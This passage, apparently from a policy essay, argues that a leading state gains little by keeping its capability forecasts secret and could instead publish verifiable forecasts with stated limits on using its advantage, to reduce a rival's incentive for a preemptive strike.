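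Keeping forecasts secret would not reliably prevent an attack either. Private forecasters already publish theirs, and a government that learned late of a rival's progress would have less time to build a hedge or negotiate. The leader could instead publish its forecasts with a way to check them and a limit on how it would use its advantage, because an alarming forecast alone would give a rival more reason to fear the leader without giving it any new reason to delay a strike.
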